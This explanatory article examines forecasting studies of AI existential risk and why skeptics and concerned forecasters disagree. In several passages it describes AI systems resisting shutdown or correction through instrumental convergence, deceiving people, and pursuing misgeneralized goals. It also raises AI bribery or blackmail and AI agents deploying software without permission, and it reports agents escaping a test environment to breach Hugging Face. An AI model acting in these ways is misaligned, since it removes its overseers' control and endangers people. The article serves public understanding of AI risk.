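# Why AI-risk skeptics and concerned forecasters would be persuaded by different evidence

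## Who are the skeptics and the concerned forecasters, and how far apart are they?

Forecasters disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to destroy human civilization this century. Some put the chance at one in five or higher and others at one in a thousand or lower, even after weeks of studying the same arguments. The high estimates come mostly from specialists in AI and its risks, and the low ones mostly from superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of predicting near-term events accurately.

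In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants for eight weeks to look for events, observable by 2030, that would change their view of the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that the two groups mostly named different events. The skeptics would respond to new lethal technologies and to AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The concerned group would respond more to news about alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

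### The 2022 tournament

The 2023 study followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June through October 2022. In it, 169 forecasters estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Some were superforecasters. The others were domain experts, a loose category that included published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general.

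The superforecasters' track record rests mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve (receive a final answer) within two years. In one large forecasting project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast for 2100 is far outside that experience, and Rosenberg and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such a long period.

Over the tournament's four stages, participants refined their own forecasts and then worked in teams, writing out the reasons for their numbers. FRI gave prizes for good rationales, so participants had a motive to share their best arguments. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for every question that resolved after 2030. Under this method, each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned a higher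 score the closer those predictions came.

Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results together with FRI, gives the medians below. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a human population below 5,000.

| AI causes this by | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
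|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The median AI expert thought AI was about eight times as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as the median superforecaster did. Experts were also gloomier than superforecasters about the other threats, including nuclear weapons and engineered disease, but the gap was widest for AI. Superforecasters did not consider AI a minor threat compared with the others. They thought it about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, although they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%).

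Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the incentives to persuade. Their paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, is the peer-reviewed account of the tournament.

Reciprocal scoring does not settle which side deserves more trust. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and within both groups the high scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth of scorers gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, which is below the superforecasters' median. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together,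 so their scores may reflect how well they know each other more than how well they predict events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

One possible explanation for the gap is that superforecasters doubt very capable AI will arrive soon. To test this, FRI surveyed participants after the tournament and asked for conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming another has happened, written P(U|C) for the probability of U given C. Here the condition was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Under that condition, the median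 chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts.

Timing evidently matters to the superforecasters, since their figure more than quadrupled. It does not account for most of the disagreement, though. With AGI by 2070 taken for granted, the experts still saw six times as much risk, compared with about nine times before. (The survey left "extinction" undefined, so the comparison is a rough one.)

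### The 2023 collaboration

FRI designed its next project, an adversarial collaboration, around that remaining disagreement. In this kind of project, people who disagree show that they can state each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence should move each side. The collaboration ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, and FRI kept it small so that participants could engage with each other at length.

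FRI chose 11 skeptics from the tournament who had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%, and who had stood out for the quality of their reasoning and for being easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people whom it expected to put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, including staff of the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the 11 people in this group also had strong public records on short-run forecasting questions, so the two groups are not simply forecasters and specialists. The way FRI chose these 22 people limits what one can infer from them about anyone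 else.

FRI selected participants for their disagreement, so the gap between the two groups is a poor measure of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in general. The skeptics began the project with a median of 0.10% for existential catastrophe, lower than the 0.38% that superforecasters as a whole had given for extinction alone. The concerned group's median of 25% was far above anything the typical AI expert had forecast in 2022.

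Every participant started from the same question, which the researchers called the ultimate question, or U: will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse." A collapse could take either of two forms, both of which had to begin before 2100 and last without a break for at least a million years:

- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars; or
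- the human population stays below 1 million.

The definition is demanding. One skeptic worked out that output of $1 trillion would mean a fall of more than 99%, and inferred that at least 85% of the present population would have to be dead. The same participant had earlier noticed that the definition also covers some slower disasters. An event before 2100 that wrecks the population or the economy beyond repair counts even if the last people die in 2120 or 2220. An AI takeover that left a large and productive human population alive would not count, however bad it might be. The philosopher Toby Ord's better-known definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is broader. One concerned participant gave a final forecast of 55% for existential catastrophe and a further 10% for an AI takeover that humanity survives.

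Before the discussions began, FRI asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might transform the world within decades, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most of the debate took place in writing on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views, then tried to think of questions whose answers might change their minds. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the British research funding agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy. FRI paid participants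 by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The calls and threads were meant to produce cruxes. A crux, in this study, is a question with an observable answer that would change someone's forecast of the ultimate question. Researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks FRI picked roughly 11 of the most promising, turned them into precise questions and asked everyone for a quick forecast of about ten minutes each, which made 33 questions in all. The best of these ideas went on to a second round. Four questions received about an hour of each forecaster's time:

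- whether a testing organization such as METR (then ARC Evals) will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild
- whether AI will cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030
- whether governments will adopt certain AI regulations
- whether world output will, in some year up to 2070, exceed its previous record by 15% or more

Nearly all the other questions resolve by 2030.

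For each possible crux, C, participants gave two numbers: the probability that C will happen, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it does. The researchers calculated the probability of a catastrophe if C does not happen, using the rule that the two cases, weighted by their likelihood, must average out to the forecaster's overall figure:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

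Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, thinks a certain event has a 50% chance of happening, and would put the risk at 16% if it did. To be consistent, the forecaster must put the risk at 4% if the event does not happen. The event is a crux for this forecaster because the forecast will move by six percentage points either way. If the forecaster would still put the risk at 10% after the event happened, the event might be important for other reasons, but it would not be a crux.

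### How far apart they were

Rosenberg and colleagues give these figures for the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Most of the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of those six attributed their change to growing government and public attention to AI that spring, so the modest convergence is weak evidence that the debate itself persuaded anyone.

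Forecasts varied a good deal around the medians. The skeptics' final forecasts ranged from one in a million to one in fifty, a far greater proportional spread than in the concerned group. The lowest starting figure in the table was a typing error, which the forecaster corrected to one in a million. Two skeptics, who started at 3% and 1.5%, account for about three quarters of their group's initial mean, which is why it is so much higher than the median. Both could start above the 1% recruitment threshold because FRI had applied it only to extinction forecasts from the year before. In the concerned group, three people started at 10% or lower, although FRI had expected all 11 to be above 10%. By the end, the most worried skeptic, at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%, held almost the same view. The labels "skeptic" and "concerned" reflect how FRI recruited people,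 so an individual's forecast can be close to those in the other group.

Forecasters could expect AI to cause an immense disaster and still give extinction a tiny probability if they thought some people in remote places would survive. To check whether this explained the disagreement, FRI asked for the chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

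The suspicion is partly right. The skeptics' median for mass death is about eight times their final median for existential catastrophe, so they do think many disasters would stop short of the end. The ratio between the groups shrinks to 32, but the gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to 31. A skeptic who disagreed with the concerned group only about the fate of the last survivors would have answered close to 32%. This doesn't look like a dispute over a definition, because most of the disagreement is about whether AI will kill people on such a scale at all.

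Many of the skeptics regarded even their own low forecasts as worryingly high. One of them, under the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another objected to calling the other camp "concerned," because this skeptic was concerned about AI too and had been grouped with the skeptics only for giving a lower number. A third argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Some skeptics also see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years, a longer period than the headline question covers, according to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a summary by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

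The superforecasters of 2022 had shown a similar attitude when FRI asked them how they would spend money and effort to reduce threats to humanity. Given an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, they assigned more to AI than to any other risk, as the experts did. They put nuclear war first and AI second only when, in the survey after the tournament, they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

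## Do they disagree because they misunderstand each other?

When the tournament's results came out in July 2023, some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many of the forecasters had not really encountered the case for AI extinction before. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he wrote that this might include some of the "AI experts" if they were people who build robot arms. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb the case in a couple of months of discussion, amid a dozen other questions. If he was right, the gap should shrink once each side has had time to learn what the other thinks.

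Alexander drew on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organizers asked each participant to focus on at least 15. That left little time to discuss the points he thought decisive, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a forecaster who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the person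 came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the same forecaster had similar doubts that never came up.

Some participants had the opposite complaint. One, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, agreed that the format was too shallow for detailed disputes, but thought the concerned camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of its views.

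Alexander did not attribute the whole gap to ignorance. Where good historical data existed, as on natural epidemics and global warming, the two groups gave similar and sensible answers, so he saw no reason to think either group incompetent. He called the dispute over AI "a real, strong disagreement." He was an example himself, since the tournament lowered his estimate of the chance of AI extinction only from 33% to between 20% and 25%.

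### What the 2023 collaboration tested

FRI designed the 2023 collaboration partly to answer these critics. It covered only AI, and FRI asked each participant for 24 to 80 hours of work. They spent between 25 and 100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours, the most FRI had asked for, and the median concerned participant spent 31, near the minimum. Because Open Philanthropy helped choose the concerned group, it is hard to argue that nobody competent made the case for worry.

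But the extra reading and sessions with AI risk experts were for the skeptics, so the project is a much better test of whether skeptics hadn't heard the case for concern than of whether concerned people hadn't heard the case for doubt.

In a final survey, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments from each side. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the answers into themes and compared the arguments each group gave for its own side with those the other group gave for that side. The names below are aliases.

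| Argument | From someone on that side | From someone on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction requires many steps | Claire: "Many steps to get from (A) now to (Z) extinction" | Yael: "Extinction looks conjunctive" |
| Killing everyone is hard | James: "Extinction or near-extinction is really hard" | Pascal: "Killing everyone is really hard" |
| Alignment is hard | Riley: "Alignment is probably a hard technical problem" | Kim: "Alignment is unsolved/unsolvable" |

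The first two arguments are the skeptics', and the third belongs to the concerned group. Both groups also knew that the skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments with little evidence behind them. Both knew that the concerned group expected commercial pressure to make AI developers careless, and that it took instrumental convergence seriously. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being stopped. One skeptic, Blake, imitated the other camp well enough to accuse his own of being "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines." (A base rate is how often something of the same kind has happened in the past.)

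The lists do not fully match. The skeptics' own arguments included doubts that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and the view that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. Neither appears as a theme in the concerned group's summary, though a few answers came close. Yael, for instance, mentioned that an AI might see no point in killing everybody.

In the other direction, the skeptics left out an argument central to the dispute. Yael, who had described the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive," gave "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for the concerned side. An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several things to all happen, and its probability falls quickly as requirements are added. If extinction takes five steps, each with an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 3%. But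 if survival takes five precautions, each with an even chance of success, survival has that probability instead. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether one expects humanity to survive unless a lot goes wrong, or to die out unless a lot goes right.

Instead of this argument, the skeptics tended to attribute to the concerned group the argument that people should prepare for an extremely dangerous scenario even if it is unlikely. They named this as one of the best arguments for concern much more often than the concerned group did. A skeptic can accept it and still forecast 0.1%, because it is about how to respond to a risk and gives no reason to think the risk is large. The concerned group, however, was claiming that catastrophe is fairly likely.

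These omissions are weak evidence of misunderstanding, since people limited to three arguments will leave out some they know. The matches are also somewhat weak evidence of understanding, because the researchers judged the similarity themselves and a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarize, perhaps one that takes longer to reach, and they claim only "moderate evidence" against the idea that the groups failed to understand each other.

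FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not directly whether that group had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or worse. Some participants added that the other group was misreading their arguments or getting facts wrong.

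### Who changed their forecast, and why

If poor understanding had kept the groups apart, eight weeks of explanation should have brought them closer together. The concerned group's median did fall, but the reasons that participants gave suggest that the skeptics' arguments had little to do with it:

| Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on an AI takeover that does not kill everyone |
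| 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness, which makes a slowdown in AI research more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People in relevant positions took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Early humans caused fewer extinctions of related species than this person had thought |
| 21% | 18% | Regulation, which the original forecast had left out |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Rosenberg and colleagues count three people as responding to policy, and their forecasts started at 60%, 25% and 21%. The one who started at 60% dropped to 30% and pointed to a change in public opinion over the preceding months, which had just led many of the field's leading figures to sign a public statement on AI risk. That 30-point drop accounts for more than half of the total fall in the concerned group's forecasts.

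The participant who went from 21% to 18% is a less clear case. This person reported thinking harder about regulation and what society would do to prevent a catastrophe, and concluding that at least the European Union and the United States would probably adopt rules that meaningfully reduce the risk. The reason concerns policy, but the project may well have prompted the deeper thinking that led to the change.

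Only the participant at the top of the table explicitly credited the discussions. The forum and the short forecasting exercises had persuaded this person to take more seriously the possibility that AI seizes power and humans survive, at least for a time. This person now gave that outcome 10% and existential catastrophe 55%, which add up to the original 65%. The participant had accepted the skeptics' point that killing everyone is hard, but still thought humanity just as likely to lose control to AI.

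Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Several of those who raised their forecasts had clearly taken in something from the other side. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, the largest rise in the group, after considering that AI might have no connection to human concerns, and that a period in which AI is gaining control but is not yet clearly superior could be dangerous. Another skeptic gave more weight to instrumental convergence after talking to someone whose estimate of the risk was higher than expected. This skeptic later became more optimistic, because restrictions on openly shared AI research seemed likely to slow the technology, and finished at 2%, down from 3%.

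A skeptic with one of the lowest forecasts found a reason to raise it without any new information about AI. On a call, this person estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the forecast, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. The skeptic recalled, "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." This reasoning is sound because a consistent forecast already equals the average of the forecasts one might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. Someone who expects to revise upward on balance should therefore do it now. The skeptic eventually raised the forecast a hundredfold, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, which is still only one in a million.

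So the skeptics did respond to arguments, but in steps that made almost no difference to a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

Academics who work with their opponents have a similar experience. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done so, reports that about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. Those collaborations could usually draw on data both sides had helped to produce, but nobody can run an experiment to test whether AI will cause an extinction by 2100.

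### What AI experts know about the arguments

A survey of AI professionals seems to support Alexander's complaint. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the people who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

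Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. For scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, the figures were 23% and 58%.

Field also asked how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, and the answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

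Respondents who were familiar with the safety literature were more likely to hold the second view. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to think that AI will remain a tool without goals (29% compared with 41%). Field concluded that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

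The link is weak, though. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample could produce much of this correlation by themselves. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried. The low response rate adds to the uncertainty, because people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

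Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading about AI risk changes people's opinions. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the nine statements again. Three passages warned of danger from advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-term scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance. The experiment could have missed a real effect, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage.

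Field's correlation is compatible with FRI's failure to produce agreement, even if learning about AI safety does make some people more worried. Field compared people who had never heard of the main ideas with people who knew them well. By the end of FRI's project, every skeptic had spent at least 25 hours on the subject, so ignorance of the basic arguments could no longer explain much of the disagreement. Hearing an argument for the first time may change a person's mind even if many more hours of discussion do not.

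The two studies also measured different things. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most of FRI's skeptics could have agreed too, since many of them considered a 1% risk alarmingly high. Learning the arguments might persuade someone who dismissed the danger to take it seriously. That change would show up clearly in Field's survey, but the person's forecast could still be far below the concerned group's 20%.

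## What does each side expect AI to be able to do, and when?

Both the skeptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration expected "powerful AI" by 2100. FRI defined this as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that it will exist by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics' low forecasts of catastrophe therefore don't come from expecting AI to stop improving soon.

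The skeptics expected a long delay between AI that is better than people at most mental work and AI that could overpower humanity, while the concerned group expected a short one.

### How fast will AI improve?

The concerned group expected a short delay mainly because recent progress had been fast. Xander, a member of that group, thought AI developers were gaining a factor of ten in efficiency every two years, and another factor of ten from higher spending. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the group also expected progress to accelerate once AI could do AI research. A human-level system could work faster and more cheaply than human researchers, so getting from human-level AI to something far beyond it might not take long.

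Ume, also in the concerned group, thought developers could reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by cleverly combining methods they already have, provided that computing power keeps growing. But Ume did not believe that more computing power alone would turn existing models into superintelligence.

Several skeptics thought AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Gus expected that AI would need new concepts, including some notion of causality, to get from matching patterns to acting independently. Others expected delays for more ordinary reasons. James thought AI experts were underestimating how long AGI would take, as people tend to do with large projects.

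Some skeptics also thought developers might run out of useful training data. Language models learn largely from text, and these skeptics expected only limited gains from more of it. In follow-up interviews, two of them told FRI that they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do. Zoe, in the concerned group, had suggested that adding more senses and a mechanism for long-term planning would produce something close to a human. Both sides seem to think that learning from the senses would be a major advance, even if they disagree about how hard it is to achieve.

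Their near-term forecasts could also be far apart. One question was whether, by 2030, an AI will, unprompted, write AI software that is better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. Pascal, a concerned participant, gave this a 75% chance, and Ash, a skeptic, gave it 10%. (Rosenberg and colleagues picked these two because each was typical of their group in how much the answer would affect their forecast.) But if it happened, Ash's forecast for 2100 would rise only from 0.1% to 0.12%, and Pascal's from 9% to 10%, so they would still disagree about as much as before.

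In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate on AI. Pinker declined, but set out his objections in an open letter in *Quillette*. One was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

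Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his case needs no special theory of intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, he wrote, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but he knows of no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability. He also thinks an AI's skills tend to improve together, so that models that are better at translation are also better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in either.

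This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to stall. Even Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter. But FRI's skeptics already thought that AI would probably surpass people at most mental work, so the argument would not change their views much. It also doesn't give a date. If Pinker is right that knowledge of the world has to come from experiments, a brilliant system may still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial.

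METR, the testing organization, has made the best-known attempt to measure the trend. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then find the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. They call this the model's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a somewhat slower recent rate, with a doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

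By May 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR had also corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

The time horizons support the concerned group's view that progress is fast, but they are weaker evidence about when AI could replace people. A model that succeeds half the time at well-defined software tasks may be of little use in work where every result has to be right, and the tests don't cover physical work.

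### Which tasks will still need people?

The skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still require humans, and gave self-driving cars as an example. A car that handles ordinary traffic still needs a driver if it can't cope with rare situations. Similarly, AI that beats people in 95% of domains might do nearly all the work of a company or an army and still depend on people for the rest.

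This dependence could protect people, because an AI that needed humans to repair power stations and make computer chips would endanger itself by killing them. One concerned participant accepted that people might be useful to an AI for a while, but expected them to become obsolete eventually, when the AI would probably discard them or stop providing for them. So the long tail gives people some safety only while it lasts, which may not be very long if AI does most AI research by then.

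Many of the remaining tasks are likely to be physical. According to Moravec's paradox, computers can match adults at some kinds of abstract reasoning more easily than they can match small children at seeing and moving. For this reason, the skeptics expected robots to lag behind other kinds of AI. They also thought an AI would need advanced physical abilities to gain power over real-world resources. Ash doubted most extinction scenarios without "crazy advancement in robotics," and attributed this doubt partly to knowing how hard it is to keep machines running.

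Quentin, in the concerned group, thought an AI would not need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it and do a lot through computer systems alone. A government might also misuse an AI and then lose control of it.

An incident in July 2026 supports part of Quentin's case. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts how AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment at OpenAI and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents didn't need bodies to do this. But breaking into a company's computers is far easier than defeating a country's armed forces, and an AI that had done both would still need some way to keep the electricity on, so robots may matter much more at the end of a takeover than at the start.

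People can treat progress in robotics very differently. For example, FRI asked whether an AI system will demonstrate by 2030 that it can follow written instructions to assemble an intricate scale model of a Ferrari. The skeptic Flint thought this 75% likely, while Yael, in the concerned group, thought it 33% likely. Flint had argued that extinction would first require AI with "major physical penetration in our lives," yet a successful demonstration would not have changed Flint's forecast of 1.1%. Yael's would have risen from 17.5% to 21%. Flint's answers are consistent if the real obstacle is getting capable robots into factories, homes and armies worldwide, since one machine that can build a model car would do little to overcome it.

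### How quickly will people adopt it?

Even when a technology works, people can take a long time to start using it. Blake, a skeptic, noted that forecasters often predict the end of old technologies too early, because they underestimate how useful those technologies still are and how attached people are to them. Ash added that the same delay would apply to anything an AI invents, including a lethal technology, since someone still has to build and deploy it.

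Some of the concerned group found this persuasive. Quentin thought the delay in integrating AI into the economy was the skeptics' "most interesting and helpful point". Zoe listed the difficulty of turning laboratory demonstrations into commercial products among the skeptics' best arguments, and wrote that there was little sign of this happening so far.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. They expect the last step to limit how fast AI can transform the economy. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to reorganize buildings and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also take decades to transform the economy,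 especially in fields where people are cautious because mistakes are dangerous.

A concerned forecaster can accept all of this about hospitals and law firms and still worry about AI companies, which are the first to use their own systems and don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. If AI speeds up their research, they might build something far more capable than people while most of the economy is still getting used to an earlier version.

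Slow adoption alone can't account for the skeptics' forecasts. If powerful AI arrived in 2050 and took 40 years to spread, it would still be in wide use by 2090. A skeptic who thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is very unlikely has to expect a much longer delay or have some other reason for optimism. One possible reason is that people might choose not to use the technology. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that someone will develop powerful AI by 2100 but it won't be widely used, perhaps because it costs too much or because societies decide together against it. The median concerned participant gave this a 4% chance.

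### Would AI kill everyone, and could it?

If AI does become powerful and widespread, the danger depends on what it tries to do. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument for worry as a series of steps:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat.
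- Because of instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any goal will try to stay in operation, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged.
- An AI that can improve its own intelligence may become far more intelligent than people in a short time.
- People will notice that the AI is not doing what they intended and try to correct it or shut it down. The AI will have a reason to resist.
- By then it may be so much more capable than people that they can't regain control.

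FRI's skeptics mostly agreed that an AI could have dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to think such goals more likely than others. Gus thought a superintelligent AI might be benevolent, indifferent or hostile, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%, while suspecting that a few other skeptics would consider that high. An indifferent AI might just as readily spend its time on pure mathematics. Blake compared the situation to how people treat cockroaches. People kill the ones in their homes, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

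Pinker made a related objection in 2026. According to IT之家, he thinks stories such as the "paperclip maximizer," in which an AI sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He does take seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He wants careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight and human control.

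Instrumental convergence is supposed to answer this objection, because it doesn't require an AI to want power for its own sake. People use land, energy and materials that an AI could put to other purposes, and they might try to turn it off. Xander argued that an AI with ambitions in space would have the fewest resources at the start, when it had only Earth, so it would have little reason to leave humans in charge of the planet. As for the cockroaches, Riley, in the concerned group, expected that an AI willing to kill 60% of humanity would not specifically care about sparing the rest. Some might die simply because the AI built huge infrastructure projects where they lived.

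Another reason the skeptics thought a dangerous AI less likely than the argument suggests was that deception and violence can harm or hinder whoever uses them. Ash pointed out that predators are careful about when they attack because they might get hurt. Dean thought a deceptive AI would have to spend resources on deceiving people and would perform worse than an honest one, so developers would probably notice it. These drawbacks are a real obstacle for an AI roughly as capable as people, but they would matter less for one that was far more capable.

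The other reason was that AI learns from human data and people set its goals and limits. One skeptic expected future systems to "grow up" in the human value system, each building on earlier ones. A concerned participant replied that a system can imitate people without working like them internally, much as a person can predict an animal's behavior without thinking like the animal. Such a system might behave well throughout training and then pursue a different goal in an unfamiliar situation. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

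Limiting an AI's goals may not be enough. Stella, in the concerned group, argued that someone will eventually build a highly intelligent system with an unlimited goal. A safe AI could protect people only if it could stop that system, and an AI that is safe because its abilities are limited probably couldn't.

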